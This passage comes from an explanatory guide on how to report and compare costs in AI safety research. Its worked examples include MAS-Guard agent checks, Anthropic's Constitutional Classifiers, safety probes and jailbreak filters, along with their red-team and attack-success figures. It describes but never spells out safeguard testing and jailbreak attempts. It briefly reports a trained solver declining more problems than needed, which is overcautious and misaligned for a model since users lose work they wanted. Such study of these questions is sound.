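| Scoring those images for safety | 44 |
| Measuring image quality | 15 |
| Total | 3,387 |

The lines add up to the stated total of about 3,400 hours. A developer that already plans to train an image generator needs only the first line, because labelling is the main cost of filtering the data. The other 89% of the hours went to testing how well filtering works. Labelling took about 47 hours per million images, so labelling a billion images would cost about $117,000 at $2.50 an hour.

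The breakdown also shows how much the compute per model depends on reusing the labels. Labelling the images took three times as many GPU-hours as training a single model on them, which took 123 hours on average, but the group could spread the labelling over 21 models. Labelling would also be a small share of the total compute for a developer training one much larger model on the same images.

Itemised figures let readers spot possible errors that a total alone would hide. Friedrich and colleagues report that four classifiers scored a million generated images in 44 hours, but labelling the training images with one of those classifiers took 47 hours per million. The 44 hours may therefore cover only one classifier. If the other three took as long, they would add 132 hours, a small increase that would bring the overall total to about 3,500 hours.

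Later experiments took about 2,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, which the researchers rightly list separately. A standard training run took about 80 GPU-hours on GB200s, compared with the average of 123 on H100s (which includes two runs of a larger model). About 1,500 of the GB200 hours went to more labelling, mostly for a stricter filter that removed every image flagged by at least one of four classifiers. The stricter filter lowered unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 13.6% but took several times as many GPU-hours to apply.

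The appendix gives no costs in money. The company Black Forest Labs and two German research organisations provided the computing, so the authors may not have been billed for it. At $2.50 an hour, the H100 time would cost about $8,500. The list also omits failed runs and early experiments, although the acknowledgements mention the latter, so it is closer to the cost of reproducing the work than the cost of the whole project.

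All three groups used AI coding assistants, but their cost statements leave out both the assistants and the authors' own time. In a project with a computing bill of $88.60, a paid coding assistant could be one of the largest expenses.

### When authors withhold part of the method

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks messages and actions in applications built from AI agents. With agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, the system lowered the success rate of attacks from 27.1% to 4.8%. Many of the checks are prompts for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another AI agent repeatedly revised and tested the prompts for three of these checks, using 2,200 examples in all.

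Kachuee and colleagues don't publish the exact prompts, because attackers could use them to develop stronger attacks. This is reasonable, but it makes the work more expensive to reproduce, because other groups would have to repeat the search or write their own prompts, which might work less well. Researchers who withhold prompts can still report how many tokens the search used, since that would hardly help an attacker.

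The cost of using such a system depends on the application. Within an agent, MAS-Guard checks each user message, each tool result, and each tool call unless the tool's definition marks it as read-only. An agent that receives one message and makes ten tool calls, one at a time, needs 15 checks (1 + 10 + 4) if four of the calls could change something. It needs 21 if the developer forgot to mark the tools used in the other six calls as read-only. An average cost per task is therefore more useful when reported with the number of checks and the tokens per check.

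Developers also need the cost of each part of a system, because they may not want every part. The checks within agents lowered attack success to 7.8% on their own. Adding simple rules written in code lowered it to 7.7%, and adding checks on what each agent may say and do lowered it to 4.8%. The rules cost almost nothing to run, but the checks on what agents may say and do need more calls to a model.

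Each new application also has a one-time cost, even though nobody has to train a model, because its developer must describe the role and limits of every agent. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex agent write these descriptions for their tests, but they warn that developers must review and maintain their own. A cost statement should include both the tokens used to draft the descriptions and the hours spent reviewing them.

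### A template and a worked example

The template below covers the costs of data and labels, training, search and failed runs, evaluation, one use, and one model update. The entries describe the invented group's probe, so the hosted model, the prices and all other figures are fictional.

| Activity | Quantity | Hardware, model or people | Unit price on 1 October 2026 | Cost | Measured or estimated | Type |
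|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels: people | 10,000 requests, 167 hours | Paid annotators | $30 an hour | $5,000 | Measured | One-time |
| Data and labels: API | 6 million tokens | Checker 2.1, a hosted model | $5 per million tokens | $30 | Measured | One-time |
| Training | 18 GPU-hours | H100, 80 GB | $2.50 an hour | $45 | Measured | One-time |
| Search and failed runs: computing | 380 GPU-hours | H100, 80 GB | $2.50 an hour | $950 | Measured | One-time |
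| Search and failed runs: discarded labels | 4,000 requests, 67 hours | Paid annotators | $30 an hour | $2,000 | Measured | One-time |
| Evaluation | 2 GPU-hours | H100, 80 GB | $2.50 an hour | $5 | Measured | One-time |
| One use | 0.1 GPU-hours per million requests | H100, 80 GB | $2.50 an hour | $0.25 per million requests | Estimated | Recurring |
| One model update: check | 200 new labels, 3.3 hours | Paid annotators | $30 an hour | $100 | Estimated | Refresh |
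| One model update: retraining, if the check fails | 20 GPU-hours | H100, 80 GB | $2.50 an hour | $50 | Estimated | Refresh |

The one-time rows add up to the project cost of $8,030. Without the search and failed runs, the reproduction cost is $5,080. A group that already has the labels pays only the $50 for training and evaluation.

A company that received the finished probe would look at the last three rows. At a million requests a day, running the probe would cost about $91 a year. The 24 model updates in the earlier example would add $2,916 for checks and retraining. If the company also sent flagged requests to a second model, it would need another row for the recurring cost of those calls.

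Authors have to decide what counts as one use. For the probe it is a request, for Xu and colleagues it would be an audit of one training run, and for Kachuee and colleagues it could be a task. For Friedrich and colleagues, the natural unit is a million images filtered. Their labels stay valid when a developer trains a new model on the same images, so the refresh cost would come from labeling new images.

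The column marking each figure as measured or estimated shows readers which numbers to trust. In the example, the group measured everything it had already spent but could only estimate future costs. Authors should explain each estimate in a note, such as "based on a test with 50,000 requests". They should also write "none" or "not recorded" instead of leaving a cell blank, because a blank could mean either.

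The full table can go in an appendix, with a summary in the main text. The invented group could write, "Building the probe cost $8,030, including $2,950 for abandoned work. Repeating it would cost $5,080, or $50 with our labels. Each model update costs $100 to check and another $50 if the probe needs retraining."

### Records to keep from the first day

A group can fill in most of the template automatically if it labels each run with its purpose, such as "search" or "evaluation", when the run starts. Working out the purpose months later is much harder.

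For each run, Alderete and colleagues' software read the processor type, the software versions and the exact version of their code from the machine and saved them, so nobody had to remember to enter them. The records show that one run used a processor that had the planned model name and 48 GB of memory. The hours in the group's cost table come from separate records of the rented machines. Saving the hours and the hourly price with each run would make it easier to calculate the cost of any part of a project.

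A group should save:

- for each run, its purpose, start and end times, number and type of processors, code version and random seed, and whether it finished, failed or stopped early
- for each API call, the exact model version, the fresh, cached and output tokens, and whether the call was a retry
- for each person, the hours spent on each task, the pay, and any labels the group later discarded
- for each model update, the result of the check and the cost of any repair
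- all invoices, and a dated copy of each price list.

An invoice includes setup, downloads and idle time, which a run log can miss, but the log shows what the money was spent on. A group using a university's processors may never receive an invoice, so its run log may be the only record of what it used.

Saving test results can also avoid the cost of new experiments. Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model again at the start of each experiment, which gave them 11 sets of results on one benchmark. Comparing these sets let them measure, at no extra cost, how much scores varied by chance. Four sets wouldn't have been enough for a reliable estimate.

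Their logs of answer length also showed that, after one round of training on another model's answers, the share of a model's answers that reached the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The model seemed to have lost abilities, but many of its answers may simply have been too long to finish. The same logs would help explain an unexpected increase in the bill, because longer answers cost more.

### What to release with the code

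The most useful release for checking costs is the run log, with a script that adds it up to produce the published table. Xu and colleagues release the number of samples, tokens and dollars used on each problem at each stage, along with code that recalculates every figure in the paper. The full text of the answers is about 15 GB, so they provide it only on request. Readers can check the costs without it and need it only to regrade the answers differently.

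To make a study cheaper to repeat, authors should first release whatever would cost the most to replace. Alderete and colleagues didn't keep their trained classifiers, but this hardly matters because a run costs about 19 cents. The archive they submitted with the paper contains more valuable material, including settings, predictions and the explanations that a larger model wrote for training. It leaves out the prompt text, which other groups can download from the original datasets.

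Friedrich and colleagues release their safety labels, which would save another group using the same images 370 hours of labelling. They also release the trained models and generated images, but restrict access to research use. Controlled access is often better than withholding material completely, because approved researchers don't have to recreate it. Kachuee and colleagues are considering controlled access for their prompts.

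For the invented group, the labelled requests matter far more than the probe. If the requests contain private information, the group may have to withhold them, but it can still publish the labelling instructions, the run log and the completed template. It should then give $5,080 as the cost of repeating the work and leave out the $50 figure, because no other group could match it without the labels.

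## Judging a claim that one method is cheaper

To check a claim that one method is cheaper than another, a reader needs the costs of both. The authors choose the rival, the unit and the conditions of the comparison, and each choice can change the answer. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- **Cheaper than what?** Almost any method looks cheap next to a rival that nobody would use.
- **In which unit?** FLOP, delay and dollars can rank the same methods differently.
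- **At what volume?** A method that is cheap to run may be expensive to build, or the reverse, as with HARP.
- **At equal quality?** A cheaper filter that misses more attacks may not be a bargain.
- **Measured or projected?** Authors often estimate a rival's cost without running it.

### What "40x" means for Anthropic's classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are the filters that guard Claude. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may discuss. The first version, published in 2025, checked prompts and replies separately. Anthropic reports that this version required 23.7% extra computing, a figure Cunningham and colleagues give as 23%.

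Two cost figures for the 2026 version have different baselines. In their abstract, Cunningham and colleagues claim a 40-fold cost reduction relative to an "exchange classifier" from the same paper. That classifier reads each reply together with its prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to spot, but it costs 50% more than the older system. Anthropic says the 2026 version adds about 1% to computing costs, measured against the cost of running Claude itself.

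The first column below comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who set the cost of their rebuilt version of the older system at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Multiple of the final system's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 29 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 43 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 |

A company replacing the older system would therefore cut its screening costs by a factor of 29, not 40. The 3.5 is also easy to misread, because the researchers label its column "Relative Compute Overhead (%)". It means that the final system costs 3.5% as much as the older classifiers, not that it adds 3.5% to the cost of running Claude. If the rebuilt system had the same 23.7% overhead as the original, the final one would add about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure.

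The 1% also depends on which model the classifiers protect. Anthropic reports that figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. If another model cost a fifth as much to run, the same screening would add about 5% to its running cost. A developer with a smaller model would learn more from the cost per million tokens screened.

The reported drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of queries with the original classifiers to 0.05% with the final system. But the rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and against that baseline the drop is 32%. The exchange classifier refused 0.038%, so the final system is about 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier but refuses about a third more queries.

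### The cost of a two-stage cascade

Much of the saving comes from a cascade, in which a cheap first check decides which conversations need a more expensive one. Let c1 be the cost of the first check, c2 the cost of the second, and p the share of conversations that the first check passes on. Every conversation incurs c1, and a share p also incurs c2, so:

average cost = c1 + p·c2

In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1, the average cost is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.433. The first classifier accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on fewer conversations would help little, because the average would be 0.333 even if none were passed on.

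The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe on activations that Claude has already computed. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. This makes c1 close to zero, so the average compute is roughly p·c2. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier, so the cascade uses about an eighteenth as much compute as running the second classifier on all traffic.

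The rest of the 40-fold reduction came from making the second classifier cheaper, with a newer base model and more efficient software. Running the updated classifier on all traffic would cost about 64 (27.8 / 0.433 or 3.5 / 0.055), compared with 150 for the exchange classifier. That is a 2.3-fold reduction, and 2.3 × 18 is about 42. Cunningham and colleagues report this reduction as 3-fold, which doesn't quite fit their other figures but may reflect rounding or different traffic. Adding the probe would cut costs by a factor of roughly 14 to 18 for a company that already ran an up-to-date classifier.

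When the first stage is nearly free, the cost is proportional to p, the share of traffic escalated, which depends on who uses the service. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so a service for biologists might escalate far more than 5.5% of its traffic. At 11%, its screening costs would double.

### Quality and training costs of the classifiers

The lower cost doesn't seem to have made the classifiers weaker, although the evidence is thin. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 on the older system. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in the final system. These counts of weaknesses are too small to show that the final system is stronger than the exchange classifier. The systems also protected different Claude models,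 and the terms of the bounty scheme changed between tests.

All of these costs are for inference. Cunningham and colleagues don't disclose how much compute the training took or what it cost to generate the synthetic conversations. They say that they trained the probe on about a quarter of their data, and that recomputing activations during training was faster than storing and reloading them, so each training run includes running the protected model over the data.

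Training is probably a small part of the total cost at Anthropic's volume, but for a company with few users it could cost more than the company saves on inference. The evidence supports a claim that the new classifiers are cheaper to run, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they were also cheaper to build.

### One probe, three rival audits

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied models that take images as well as text. Some requests to these models are dangerous only in combination with the image, such as asking how to serve food that the photograph shows is spoiled. The researchers trained a probe on activations that the model had already computed, and compared its speed with three ways of auditing a request:

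- An independent audit runs the whole model again with a safety prompt and generates an answer.
- A shared-encoder audit reuses the processed image but runs the language part again.
- A cache-reuse audit adds the safety prompt to the model's stored processing of the original request, so the model has to process only the new text.

Any of these would be a reasonable baseline. The table gives the time per request in milliseconds for two of them on Qwen3-VL-8B, with multiples of the probe's time in brackets. The shared-encoder audit took between 51.9 and 112.0 milliseconds in separate tests on two models.

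| Method | One request at a time | 32 requests at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.234 | 0.100 |
| Independent audit | 95.8 (409) | 112.3 (1,123) |
| Cache-reuse audit | 45.3 (193) | 9.9 (99) |

With the results for a smaller model, SmolVLM2, the multiples range from 45 to more than 1,400. The researchers could have put any of these in a headline without making a measurement error, but they treat the times as their main result and give ratios only for equal batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Dividing 95.8 by 0.100 would give a ratio of 958, but it would compare an audit of one request with a probe running on a batch of 32.

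Further time savings stop mattering once a method adds very little to the total. In a separate test, the probe added only 0.36% to the 68 milliseconds that Qwen took to process a request before answering, so a probe twice as fast would make no noticeable difference. The probe also didn't save memory, with a peak of 16.57 GiB compared with 16.53 GiB for the audit.

The methods weren't equally good at detecting danger. Zhang and colleagues set each one to flag about 5% of harmless requests. On Qwen, the probe caught 41.3% and 29.9% of dangerous requests in two benchmarks, while a second pass with a safety prompt caught 52.9% and 55.8%. On SmolVLM2, the probe caught more than the second pass in both. These figures still don't give a cost at equal accuracy, because the researchers timed audits in which the model wrote out an answer but measured detection with a probe on the second pass.

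A flawed test, in which the same photographs could appear in the training and test data, would have made the probe look both cheaper and better than the second pass. In that test, the Qwen probe caught 88.0% of dangerous requests in the second benchmark, compared with 76.1% for the second pass. On new photographs, it caught little more than half as many as the second pass.

The study also includes a cascade that saved little time. The probe flagged some requests and sent the rest to the independent audit. In one benchmark, about 91% of requests went to the audit, so the average time on Qwen fell only from 95.8 to 87.2 milliseconds. Across both models and benchmarks, these cascades also caught fewer dangerous requests than the better of the two methods did alone.

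### A rival that nobody ran

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for wrong labels in the data used to align language models. For each record, the method adds similar records to the prompt one at a time and measures how each changes the probability a model gives to the human label. An unusually large shift suggests a mistake. Scoring 160,800 pairs of responses took 9.69 GPU-hours on A100s.

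They compare this with 2,600 GPU-hours for Data Shapley, which values each record by retraining a model on many different subsets of the data. From this they claim to use 268 times less computing. But they estimated the 2,600 GPU-hours without running Data Shapley. They assumed 100 retrainings and projected 26 GPU-hours for each from the measured speed of training. The advantage would be 27-fold with 10 retrainings and almost 2,700-fold with 1,000.

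Song and colleagues label the figure as a projection and call 100 runs a conservative minimum. This is reasonable, since an exact calculation would take vastly more. The weakness of the comparison is that hardly anyone would use Data Shapley on a dataset this large. Other rivals give very different results:

| Rival | GPU-hours | Measured or projected | Rival's cost divided by the new method's |
|---|---|---|---|
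| Data Shapley, 100 retrainings | 2,600 | Projected | 268 |
| TracIn, which uses gradients from training | 100.5 | Projected | 10.4 |
| Each record's loss after 600 training steps | 8.4–12.4 | Measured | 0.9–1.3 |
| KNN-Shapley, which uses text similarity and labels | 0.24 | Measured | 0.02 |

KNN-Shapley is about 40 times cheaper than the new method, but its scores had essentially no correlation with how useful the records were as examples. The training loss costs about the same as the new method and ranks the contradictory labels somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.706 compared with 0.657, but a group can use it only after training on the faulty data. The new method is therefore most useful to groups that want to clean their data before training.

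The 268-fold figure also covers only GPU time. The full method sends 8,500 suspicious pairs of conversations to Gemini 3.1 Pro for a decision, and the researchers count those calls separately. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the GPU time would cost about $24. The calls would cost more in total if each cost over 0.3 cents, which is likely because the model has to read both conversations and explain its verdict.

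Another comparison in the same paper is much stronger, because the researchers ran both methods themselves and reported how much accuracy the quicker one lost. They tested their method and a more thorough version of it on 200 records. The quick version needed 16 forward passes per record and the thorough one 301, a 19-fold difference. The two versions' rankings had an average correlation of 0.66, not far below the 0.73 between two halves of the thorough version's results.

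### Matching one budget and not another

Researchers often give competing methods equal amounts of a resource so that a better result can't come just from using more of it. This controls only for the resource they match. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a solver model to write code or decline to answer. An auditor model tried to write a test that the code would fail, and a controller adjusted both models' rewards during training.

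Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor for comparison. Both approaches used 150 optimiser steps (updates to a model's weights) in each of 80 rounds, split equally between the solver and the auditor when there was one. However, the auditor also had to generate tests, and the system had to run them. The researchers acknowledge that this made their method slower and used more compute for inference.

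Suppose, for example, that generating answers takes 40 seconds per step for each model and updating the weights takes 20 seconds. A step then takes 60 seconds with the solver alone and 100 seconds with both models, so the same number of steps takes two-thirds longer with both.

The extra cost probably doesn't explain the result. With the new method, the solver submitted wrong code in 28.6% of all samples, compared with 62.2% for the solver trained alone. The lone solver's accuracy on the problems it attempted peaked after four rounds on new tasks and then stayed roughly flat, so more training time might not have helped. The main claim, a 52% reduction, is also based on a fairer comparison, with a solver and auditor trained together with fixed rewards, which had similar extra costs. But each result comes from a single training run.

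Alongside the reduction, the solver learned to decline more often, and it solved fewer problems overall on a separate coding benchmark than a version trained with a simple fixed reward. A user who wants as many correct programs as possible might prefer the fixed-reward version, even if both cost the same to train.

Comparing methods at equal optimiser steps helps show whether one learns more from each update. A claim that one is cheaper also needs a comparison at equal GPU-hours or dollars, including the time spent generating answers and running tests.

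### When FLOP, delay and dollars disagree

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether jailbreak filters that run on ordinary processors (CPUs) can replace those that need GPUs. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Two of the CPU filters, a support vector machine (SVM) and a set of decision trees called LightGBM, rely mainly on how often words and character sequences appear. The GPU filters are small language models.

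The costs below are per million requests at Amazon's cloud prices on 15 December 2025. The last two columns show the share of attacks each filter caught, first when the attacks came from sources like those in its training data and then in a test designed around new sources.

| Filter | Processor | Delay | Cost per million | Familiar attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 95.5% | 27.0% |
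| LightGBM | CPU | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | GPU | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 97.1% | 66.5% |

LightGBM is the slowest filter in the table but the second cheapest. It takes twice as long as Mamba but costs less than half as much, because its CPU machine costs $0.202 an hour and Mamba's GPU machine costs $1.006. A team running a chat service might choose Mamba to reduce delay, while a group checking old logs overnight would do better with LightGBM if it expected only familiar attacks.

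FLOP would give a third comparison. By the usual formula for a forward pass, Mamba, with 129 million parameters, needs about 26 billion FLOP for a 100-token prompt. Gemma has roughly 15 times as many parameters, so it needs roughly 15 times as many FLOP, but it takes only twice as long and costs only twice as much. LightGBM is slower than Mamba, even though it probably makes at most tens of thousands of comparisons per request, which is far less arithmetic.

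The clearest case is Mamba itself, which the researchers ran on both a GPU and a CPU. The FLOP count was the same, but the delay rose from 24.3 milliseconds on the GPU to 1,696 on the CPU, and the cost per million requests rose from $6.80 to $336. The $336 figure implies an hourly price of about $0.71, so it seems to be based on a larger machine than the other CPU figures are. At $0.202 an hour, the CPU cost would be $95, still 14 times the GPU cost.

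The dollar figures are partly projections. Majhi and colleagues measured delays on a 32-core server and an A100 but used prices for much smaller machines, one with four virtual processors and one with a less powerful GPU. The filters would probably run more slowly on the machines whose prices they used. The calculation is:

cost per million requests = hourly price × delay in milliseconds ÷ 3.6

The researchers print 3,600 where 3.6 is needed to get the cost per thousand requests, but most of their results are right. The exception is the SVM, which should cost $0.19 instead of the reported $0.17. That makes Gemma 71 times as expensive as the SVM, rather than 80 times.

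The formula also assumes that the machine is always busy and handles one request at a time. A service that received 1,000 requests a day and rented the CPU machine around the clock would pay $4.85 a day, or $4,850 per million requests, with either the SVM or LightGBM. A very busy service could process many requests together on a GPU, which might make the GPU filters much cheaper.

Quality matters more than these differences if attackers keep changing their methods. Both CPU filters missed almost three-quarters of the new attacks. Mamba caught nearly all of them, but its reported accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test. Mamba may also have had an advantage, because the researchers retrained the CPU filters without the new sources but used one trained version of Mamba for every test.

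Majhi and colleagues also built a cascade of simple text rules, LightGBM and Mamba. In the test with new attacks, 20.3% of prompts reached Mamba. The researchers put the average cost at $3.58 per million requests, 1.9 times cheaper than using Mamba for everything. They seem to have left out the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts that went on to Mamba. With that cost included, the cascade formula gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80, or $4.15, which is 1.6 times cheaper. The cascade caught only 40% of the new attacks, compared with 97.5% for Mamba alone.
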